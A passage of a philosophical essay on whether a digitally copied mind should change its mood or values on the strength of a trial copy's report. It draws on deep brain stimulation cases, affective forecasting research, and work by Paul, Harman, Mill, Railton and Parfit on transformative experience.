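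They settled on 3 volts, which kept both his happiness and his anxiety close to normal. The next day he asked Synofzik to turn the voltage up, because he wanted to be "a little happier" in the coming weeks. By then he was no longer in the state he had rated 10, so that state can't have been distorting his judgement, although the milder current was still on. Synofzik refused, partly because he thought people should have room for natural swings in mood. A few minutes at 4 volts couldn't have shown the man what weeks of it would be like.

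Patients can detect a change that nobody has told them about. In 2003 the neurologist Helen Mayberg and the surgeon Andres Lozano operated on their first patient with severe depression, a former nurse, and told her not to expect anything in particular. They switched on the lowest contact on the implanted electrode and raised the voltage, but nothing happened. When they tried a contact half a millimetre higher, she asked whether they were doing something to her. She described a sudden calm and a feeling like seeing the first shoots of spring. Both vanished when they turned the current off.

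Expectation can't easily explain what she said, because she had no cue that anything had changed. But her first reaction was a poor guide to the long-term effect. According to Nautilus, patients who felt this immediate lift had a good chance of becoming less depressed over the following months, but the lasting improvement came gradually and had nothing to do with euphoria.

Physical signs can support a report. *Stimulation dependent induction of fear and depression in deep brain stimulation* describes a 58-year-old man with Parkinson's disease who felt severe fear during test stimulation. The fear returned when the doctors repeated the test, and his heart raced and he sweated. A change in how he used a rating scale wouldn't explain those signs. He later became severely depressed, even though the device controlled his movements very well.

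Other cases suggest that stimulation can change how people evaluate things as well as how they feel. Heldmann, Berding and colleagues (2012), in *Deep Brain Stimulation of Nucleus Accumbens Region in Alcoholism Affects Reward Processing*, tested a 38-year-old man on a gambling task. He chose more carefully with the stimulator on than with it off. This is only one patient, and more careful choices aren't necessarily worse, but a mood edit could similarly change how the copy judges risk.

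Nautilus recounts a 1986 case of an American woman who had an electrode implanted in her thalamus to relieve chronic pain and was given a device for controlling the current. She found the stimulation erotic and began spending whole days on it. Over two years she lost interest in her husband and children, neglected her hygiene and developed a sore on the finger she used to adjust the current. If someone had asked her to rate those days, she might have rated them very highly, and the rating might even have matched how they felt. The original should therefore ask what its copy has been doing as well as how it feels.

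### When the two states disagree

Patients who can switch between states don't always want the same thing in both. *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making* (Meier and D'Sa, 2025) proposes asking people with brain stimulators about important treatments twice, once with the device on and once with it off. Its invented patient, Ruth, has bowel cancer. When her stimulator is on, her mood is low and she refuses a difficult operation that might prolong her life, but when it is off, she feels able to face the operation. She understands her options equally well in both states.

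They suggest five ways to resolve such a disagreement. The doctor could follow the answer the patient gave in her usual state, her latest answer or her earliest one. The doctor could also show her the reasons she gave in the other state and ask again, or change the treatments on offer until she makes the same choice in both states. None of these gives the patient a neutral point of view, because the device is always either on or off when she answers. People also tend to incorporate the effects of stimulation into their own reasoning without noticing.

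The original and its copy face the same difficulty. Preferring the answer from the usual state makes sense for a patient who will go on living in that state, but an original that adopts the edit will leave its usual state for good. Its history is a reason to prefer the unedited answer, but it would live with the edit from then on, which is a reason to prefer the edited one. Changing the offer looks more promising than choosing between the two answers. If the original is wary of a 25-point lift and the copy wouldn't give up its new mood entirely, both might accept a lift of 10 points.

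Copying has a practical advantage over a stimulator, because an original and its copy can talk to each other while they are in different states. A stimulator can't be on and off at once, so a patient has to give her reasons in one state and answer them later in the other. The original could also remove the edit from the copy after a month and ask it to compare the two states from memory. But the copy's memory may be no more reliable than that of the former colostomy patients. A copy that has lost its good mood may remember the month as worse than it was, or may miss the mood badly.

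One real patient made a choice like the original's. *Manipulation of mental competence* (2004) describes a 62-year-old man with advanced Parkinson's disease. With his stimulator on, he could move acceptably, but he was manic and ran up serious debts, and his doctors judged him unable to make his own decisions. At a setting that restored his judgement, he was bedridden. No setting in between avoided both problems. While unstimulated and competent, he chose to have the stimulation and live in a psychiatric hospital.

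He had been in both states, and he chose between them while in the one that left his judgement intact. Unlike him, an original with a good report from its copy would be choosing a state it had never been in. His choice doesn't show that mania was pleasant, though, since he had a strong reason to want to move again.

### Trials on one patient

Doctors sometimes test a drug on a single patient by alternating it with a placebo in random order. The patient rates her symptoms throughout, and neither she nor the doctor knows which treatment she is taking. Suppose she goes through four pairs of periods, each with one period on the drug and one on the placebo. If the drug does nothing, it has only a one in sixteen chance of looking better than the placebo in all four pairs.

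This keeps the patient's hopes from affecting her ratings, as they may if she sees the voltage being turned up. It works best for drugs that act and wear off quickly. Meier and D'Sa note that psychoactive drugs have half-lives of a few hours to several weeks, and suggest comparing patients' choices on and off short-acting ones such as the stimulant methylphenidate. Even then, stopping the drug can cause withdrawal symptoms, and some of its effects on the brain may remain.

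An original could run a cleaner version with two copies, one with the edit and one without, and tell neither which it was. They could live through the same month at the same time, so nobody would have to wait for the edit to wear off. Hanson foresaw in 1994 that people could combine crude changes to copied minds, like the effects of drugs, with the ability to "rerun experiments from identical starting points". He was thinking of investors who want to change workers' values, which he didn't advocate, but the method would work just as well for an original.

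Even if the copies aren't told whether they have the edit, one whose mood rises by 25 points will probably guess, just as a patient can often recognize a strong drug by its effects. Concealment also removes only the part of the 85 that comes from expecting to feel better. If the edit itself changes how the copy uses the scale or makes its judgement more positive, it will do so whether or not the copy knows about it.

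### How much of the 25 points to believe

The two copies could also help to estimate *d*. Both remember the original's life before the copying, including days that the original rated at the time. At the end of the month, the original could show them records of thirty of those days, without the old ratings, and ask them to rate the days again. The edit can't have changed how those days felt, so if the edited copy rates them higher than the unedited copy, the difference must come from its scale, its judgement or its memory.

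Suppose the unedited copy rates its month 63 on average, because the month was slightly better than usual. The edited copy's 85 is 22 points higher. But the edited copy also rates the old days, which the edit never touched, 8 points higher on average than the unedited copy does (69 versus 61). Subtracting those 8 points leaves 14 as a rough estimate of how much better the edited copy felt.

The correction could be too large. A good mood can improve a memory more than it improves a rating made on the same day, as the students who listened to Mozart suggest, and in that case the true figure is above 14. The correction could also be too small, if the copy is generous only about its present life. Hanson describes a more direct check, in which one em reads the surface of another's mind by putting parts of its own brain into the same state. The original could then feel some of the copy's mood,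 but it would have to take on that mood for a while, which might affect its judgement too.

Edited copies' behavior over several years may be better evidence than any rating. Hanson expects that only a limited set of changes to ems would be possible. *Variations*, a chapter of the same book, suggests that after an initial burst of exploration, new changes may not add much value. If so, an original would often be considering an edit that many others had already lived with, and could check whether they had kept their friends, done their work and left the edit in place. Leaving the edit in place is weaker evidence than it looks, because the woman with the thalamic electrode didn't want to stop either.

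## Can a copy's report settle whether to change one's values?

A value edit changes what a mind wants, and with it the standard the mind will later use to judge the edit, whereas a mood edit can leave its wants much the same.

Suppose the original is an ambitious composer. It cares about music more than anything else, works most of its waking hours and is often lonely. It is considering an edit that would make it care about friendship instead of music, and it gives the edit to a trial copy first. A year later the copy reports that it is content. It sees its friends most days, hardly ever writes a note and doesn't miss it. The composer might then reason as follows:

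1. Surrogate reports predict feelings, often better than imagination does.
2. A copy is the closest surrogate anyone could have.
3. So the composer would be content after the edit.
4. Contentment after the edit is what should decide whether to adopt it.
5. So the composer should adopt the edit.

### Where the forecasting evidence stops

The experiments on surrogation and the copy's similarity to its original give the composer fairly good reason to expect to be content. However, the edit may also have changed how the copy judges its own life.

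The forecasting evidence has no bearing on the premise that contentment should decide. If surrogate reports were perfectly accurate, the composer would know exactly how content it would be, but it would still have to ask whether that was a good enough reason to stop caring about music. The women in the dating experiment didn't face this question. They presumably wanted a pleasant five minutes both before and after the date, so they could learn from an earlier woman's rating how much they would get of something they already wanted. The composer, however, learns from the copy's report how well it would do at something it doesn't yet care much about.

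Suppose the composer makes another copy and edits it to care only about counting bathroom tiles. This copy may well be more contented than the one that cares about friends, because friends quarrel and move away, but it will never run out of tiles. If contentment after the edit should decide the matter, the composer should make the same edit. Some people would accept that conclusion, but they would need a philosophical reason, which speed-dating experiments can't provide.

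People don't generally treat mood as decisive. The colostomy patients, for example, reported good moods yet would still give up months of life for a normal bowel. But this is evidence about what people care about, and they could be wrong to care about it.

### Paul on transformative experience

The philosopher L. A. Paul doubts that people can make choices like the composer's by working out what each life would be like. She calls an experience epistemically transformative if a person can learn what it is like only by having it. Her example is Mary, a fictional scientist from the work of the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary has spent her life in a black-and-white room and knows all the science of colour, but she still learns something when she first sees red. An experience is personally transformative if it changes what it is like to be the person who has it, perhaps by replacing her core preferences.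 In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (2015), Paul argues that having a first child is usually transformative in both ways.

A woman deciding whether to have a child by comparing what her possible lives would be like has to put a value on each one. Paul argues that if she can't know what motherhood is like, she can't rationally give it a value, so she can't use this method to choose rationally for or against having a child. A cautious rule, such as picking the option whose worst outcome is least bad, doesn't help, because it also needs values for the outcomes.

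Paul doesn't think other parents can tell someone what having a child would be like for her. Telling someone that Vegemite tastes a bit like Marmite doesn't help if she has tasted neither. Statistics about parents' wellbeing might show which choice is likely to turn out better, but Paul finds it bizarre to choose on that basis alone. She imagines a woman called Sally, who has always thought a child would make her happy, deciding against one purely because of the figures.

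Paul considers a case very close to a trial copy. In a footnote, she says that a perfect duplicate of you who had a child and described the experience to you probably couldn't teach you what it is like. Later, she grants that if a duplicate told you what values to assign, you could apply ordinary decision theory, but she dismisses the case as science fiction. This concession matters for a digital mind because the copy can tell the composer how good the edited life feels, even if it can't convey what that life is like.

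The edited life may not be so hard to imagine. The composer has probably had friends, and it knows what it is like to be indifferent to things other minds love. Harman (2015) makes a similar point about parenthood in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*. She had a much younger sister and had watched a close friend raise a baby, and loving her own child felt much as she had imagined. The composer may find it harder to decide how much the edited life's pleasures should count than to imagine that life.

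### Are transformative experiences harder to predict?

If Paul is right, people should be worse at predicting how transformative experiences will make them feel than how ordinary ones will. Mathony and Messerli (2022), in *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting*, tested this with the 84 studies that Levine and colleagues had pooled. They kept only the studies that asked about happiness in general and fit one of the two categories. This left four studies of transformative experiences, with 926 participants, and 44 of ordinary ones, with 4,104.

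The average size of the error was 0.71 standard deviations for transformative experiences and 0.70 for ordinary ones. A further test showed that any difference between the two was too small to matter. Mathony and Messerli conclude that Paul's main argument fails if happiness forecasts are a fair measure of what she has in mind.

Four studies can't support such a firm conclusion. The test has 2,367 degrees of freedom, so it must have treated participants as separate measurements, although everyone in a study shares one effect size. A rough recalculation that counts studies instead puts the difference between about −0.4 and +0.4, so transformative experiences could be considerably harder or easier to forecast.

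An average error of 0.7 is also poor for imagination with either kind of experience, so the composer has reason to consult its copy whoever is right. But all these studies measured how happy people were, so none of them could show whether a person should exchange her values for ones that would make her happier.

### Opening the box

Some of Paul's critics argue that a person can know an experience is worth having without knowing what it is like. Harman imagines a box that many people have opened. They all report an amazing new experience and are glad they opened it. They don't seem deluded, and their lives seem more fulfilling than before. Harman argues that she could rationally open the box without any idea of what was in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes a similar mystery box proposed by Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa.

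The same entry describes a difficulty raised by the philosopher Sarah Moss. Suppose half of all mothers say that childbirth was miraculous, but only a tenth of those who declined an epidural say so. A woman who might decline one doesn't know that her chance is a half, because she may belong to the group with the lower figure. A trial copy largely removes this worry because it is so similar to the composer.

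The box example works because Harman and the people who opened the box seem to agree about what makes a life fulfilling. A value edit is like a box that changes what people consider wonderful when they open it.

In *Becoming a Vampire*, the opening chapter of her 2014 book on transformative experience, Paul imagines that your friends have all become vampires and urge you to join them. They say their lives now have a sense of purpose, but they can't explain it to a human. Paul accepts that their testimony is informative, but she is wary of relying on it alone because they now have the preferences of vampires.

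The psychologist Paul Bloom took up the example in a dialogue, *Arguing with the Vampire* (2019). In *Reply to Symposiasts*, Paul (2019) agrees with Bloom that people should listen to research on what makes them happy. But she points out that even if everyone who had a frontal lobotomy were content afterwards, that wouldn't be a good reason to have one.

The lobotomy shows that contentment isn't always enough, though it may still count for something. The comparison is also unfair, because a lobotomy damages the patient's mind, while the composer's copy may think as clearly as ever. A better comparison is someone with sound judgement who has become attached to something new.

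Harman discusses such attachments in connection with "I'll be glad I did it" reasoning. A student who expects to be glad tomorrow that she studied tonight has a good reason to study, because she already wants to pass the exam. A fourteen-year-old considering having a baby may also correctly expect to be glad she did, because she will love the child. But she doesn't love that child yet, and her future love is no evidence that having a baby at fourteen is a good idea.

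Harman advises asking people why they judge their lives as they do. Suppose the copy says it would never go back because it couldn't bear to lose its friends Ana and Tomas. The edit helped create that attachment, and the composer doesn't share it. If the copy says instead that it no longer lies awake for a week after a bad review, the composer can weigh that reason now, because it already dislikes lying awake.

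### Judges who know both lives

In *Utilitarianism*, first published in 1861, John Stuart Mill proposed settling which of two pleasures is better by asking people who know both. He held that if all or nearly all of them decidedly prefer one, whether or not they feel morally obliged to, it is the more valuable. Mill gave no weight to a satisfied fool who thinks himself better off than a dissatisfied Socrates, because the fool knows only one of the two lives.

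Mill's judges must be equally able to appreciate and enjoy both pleasures. The copy remembers years of composing and has had a year of close friendships, but the edit has taken away much of what music meant to it, so it isn't well qualified to compare them. Mill thought that many people who give up higher pleasures for lower ones have already lost the capacity for the higher. He might have said the same of the copy, though he would hardly have called friendship a low pleasure. The composer isn't well qualified either if friendship has never meant much to it.

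The composer could try to make a better judge by editing a copy to care about friendship without caring any less about music. But whoever decided how much the copy cared about each would largely determine its verdict.

### Would a better-informed self give better advice?

Some philosophers define a person's good by the advice a fully informed version of her would give. In 1986, Peter Railton proposed that what is good for someone is what he would want his actual self to want if he knew everything relevant about himself and his circumstances and reasoned without error. In Railton's example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, not realizing that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. A better-informed Lonnie would want his actual self to want clear fluids.

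The adviser has to say what the actual person should want in his own situation, which can differ from what the adviser wants for himself. The composer should therefore ask its copy "What should I do, given what I care about?" as well as "Are you content?" Even a contented copy could sensibly answer that the composer should stick to music.

In 1994, David Sobel asked how such an adviser would get to know the lives it has to compare. It could learn facts about each life from reports, but they might not convey what the life is like for the person living it. It could instead live each life in turn, but what it learned from one would affect how it experienced the next, and someone who remembers the alternatives can't experience some lives properly. For example, a life of contented friendship may feel different to someone who remembers being a great composer. The adviser could forget each life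 before starting the next and recall them all at the end, but Sobel doubted that this would produce a single point of view from which to compare them.

The copy has experienced the edited life, which the composer knows only from the copy's report. Neither has experienced the next thirty years of composing.

Connie Rosati raised a different problem in 1995. Acquiring so much information and experience could change a person's traits and concerns until the actual person had no reason to accept this better-informed version of herself as an authority on what is good for her.

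This objection is even stronger against the copy. Railton's adviser changes its mind because of what it learns, but the copy's values changed because the composer had them rewritten. The copy's preference for friendship is therefore no evidence that it has discovered that friendship is better than music. A report would be more persuasive if it came from an unedited copy that had spent a year among good friends and come to prefer friendship to composing. Even then, the composer would want to know whether the copy had learned something or simply got out of the habit of composing.

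### Would the composer's values last without the edit?

A composer that refuses the edit in order to keep its values may lose them anyway. In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) argued that people underestimate how much they will change. In one study, 2,717 adults aged 18 to 68 rated the importance of ten values, such as success and security. Some then estimated how they would have rated them ten years earlier, and others predicted how they would rate them ten years later.

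The researchers compared how much people expected to change over the next decade with how much people ten years older remembered changing over the previous one. For example, they compared 30-year-olds' predictions with 40-year-olds' memories. People predicted less change than the older group remembered. The gap was smaller at older ages but persisted among those over 50.

Jarrett (2013), in *"The End of History Illusion" Illusion*, objected that the finding relied on people's memories of their past selves. The researchers had checked memories of personality against a separate survey that tested 3,808 adults twice, about ten years apart. The agreement between the two tests was 0.52, where 1 would mean no change. The agreement between current and remembered personality was 0.51, and between current and predicted personality it was 0.65. So people seemed to remember about the right amount of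 change but predict too little. The researchers reported no such check for values.

The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg found a subtler problem, and a statistics blog post, *Reflecting on the end of history illusion illusion* (2013), agreed with him. Suppose a woman knows that her concern for success will rise or fall by 2 points, but not which. Her best prediction is no change. If a thousand people like her make that prediction, the average predicted change is 0 and the average actual change, ignoring direction, is 2, although nobody has underestimated anything. The values study measured change this way.

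Another of the 2013 studies avoids the problem. In it, 1,163 people simply said how much they had "changed as a person" in the past ten years and how much they expected to change in the next ten. They still expected less change than older people remembered. This is better evidence of a real illusion, but it relies on memory and doesn't measure change in values separately.

Later work measured actual change, but in life satisfaction rather than values. Harris and Busseri (2019) used an American survey with three waves about nine years apart, and concluded that most people had predicted their future satisfaction accurately or expected too much change. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020), in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, replied that this conclusion rested on averages, which can barely move while individuals change a lot, because rises and falls cancel out. When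 they reanalysed the data person by person, satisfaction had changed by 0.15 points more than people predicted.

This reanalysis also leaves out the direction of each change, so Ellenberg's objection applies to it too. Random variation in the answers may also have inflated the actual changes. A man whose satisfaction is steady might rate it 7 in one wave and 8 in the next, while his prediction, made in the same sitting as the first rating, is likely to be close to 7.

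It is still plausible that people underestimate how much their values will change, but the evidence is weaker than the 2013 paper suggested. The composer should at least not assume that refusing the edit would preserve its love of music permanently. An unedited copy that ran ahead for ten subjective years could give it some idea of how its values might change without the edit. The edited copy may also underestimate future change if it promises that it will always care most about its friends.

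### Should later contentment count?

A hedonist, who thinks that only pleasure and pain matter in themselves, can accept that later feelings should decide. A hedonist composer would still need to know how it would feel without the edit, because the copy's contentment is no reason to make the edit if the composer would be just as content writing symphonies. It would also need to trust that the copy's contentment was real. And it would have to seriously consider the tile-counting edit, unless it had reason to think that tiles would eventually become boring.

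Other theorists give later values some weight without letting them decide everything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Richard Pettigrew proposes combining the values of a person's past, present and future selves into one overall score for each option. The following simplified version uses invented numbers from 0 to 100. By the composer's present values, a life of music is worth 80 and a life of friendship 45. By the edited values, a life of friendship is worth 85. If the composer refuses the edit and its values stay the same, music scores 80. If it adopts the edit and the edited self gets a weight of *w*, friendship scores

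45(1 − *w*) + 85*w* = 45 + 40*w*.

This is more than 80 only if *w* is above 0.875. If each year of life counts equally, a composer with 10 years behind it and 90 ahead gives the edited self a weight of 0.9 and should adopt the edit. If the composer instead has 30 years behind it, the weight is 0.75 and the composer should refuse.

The copy's report supplies only the 85. The composer has to supply the 45 itself, and the weight has to come from a theory of how to treat changing selves. The calculation assumes that 85 means as much to the edited self as it would to the composer, which is hard to establish. Paul also objects that this method treats a person's future self like another member of a committee.

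On the opposite view, a person's present values should decide. Derek Parfit described a young Russian socialist who will one day inherit a fortune and fears that wealth will corrupt him. He tells his wife to regard him as no longer existing if he loses his ideals. A report from his future self, now a contented landowner, wouldn't reassure him and might confirm his fear. The philosopher Rebecca Chan argues similarly that if religious conversion would turn an unbeliever into a different person in the sense that matters for self-interest, the believer's happiness gives the unbeliever no self-interested reason to convert.

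It is debatable whether the composer's edit would go that far. In studies the encyclopedia describes, people considered moral traits and personality most central to who someone is. They also regarded losing a trait that shaped much of a person's life as drastic, and music shapes nearly everything the composer does.

Paul thinks a person can turn down a happier life without being confused or perverse, because she may prefer to remain who she is. She can also accept the happier life to discover who she would become. Either choice can be reasonable if she understands what she is choosing.

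One problem with letting present values decide is that a ten-year-old who learned that adults care little for toys could use the same reasoning to refuse to grow up. A natural reply is that growing up brings understanding as well as new tastes, while the composer's edit may only replace one concern with another. If that difference matters, the composer should look at what the copy has come to understand, and the copy's contentment is a poor measure of that.

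### What the copy can tell a composer that puts music first

A composer that lets its present values decide can still learn a lot from the copy. It should ask for facts that it can judge for itself:

- Conduct: Did the copy finish the quartet it had promised to an ensemble? Does it tell its friends the truth when they won't like it?
- Abilities: Can it still hear a wrong note in a full orchestra? Could it write a good piece if a friend asked for one?
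- Side effects: Has it become anxious when it is alone, or easier to exploit?

Paul gives an example of a loss that a happiness rating can miss. A man blind from birth may find it harder to get around after gaining sight, because he has spent his life building skills that suit blindness. His relationships with his wife and children are likely to change too. The composer's abilities might similarly depend on its values. If the copy no longer cares enough to practise, its ear may get worse even though the edit didn't change its hearing.

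The composer can also listen to what the copy wrote. Suppose the copy wrote only three pieces in the year, instead of the composer's usual twelve, but the composer thinks two of them are better than anything it has written itself. Then the composer has a reason to want more friendship for the sake of the music. It might get the same benefit from weekly dinners with friends, without changing its values.

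The copy's reasons may also be worth hearing. It might have noticed, for instance, that its old colleagues stopped sending it honest criticism because it took offence so easily. The composer could check this and act on it without changing its values. If the copy instead offers an argument for friendship, the composer could test that argument on an unedited copy. If the argument persuades only edited copies, it probably persuades them because of the edit.

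The composer shouldn't take these answers entirely on trust, since a value edit may affect honesty. A copy that cares above all about friendship might want the composer's company and describe its new life a little too favourably to get it. Finished scores, messages and other people's accounts are harder to distort.

If the facts look promising, the composer could start with a smaller edit, such as caring slightly more about friendship while keeping its love of music. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit suggested approaching big decisions in reversible steps, as couples do when they live together before marrying. But the composer's willingness to turn back might weaken with each step. It could approve every small edit by the values it held at the time and still end up with values it would have refused at the start, so it should write down beforehand what would make it stop.
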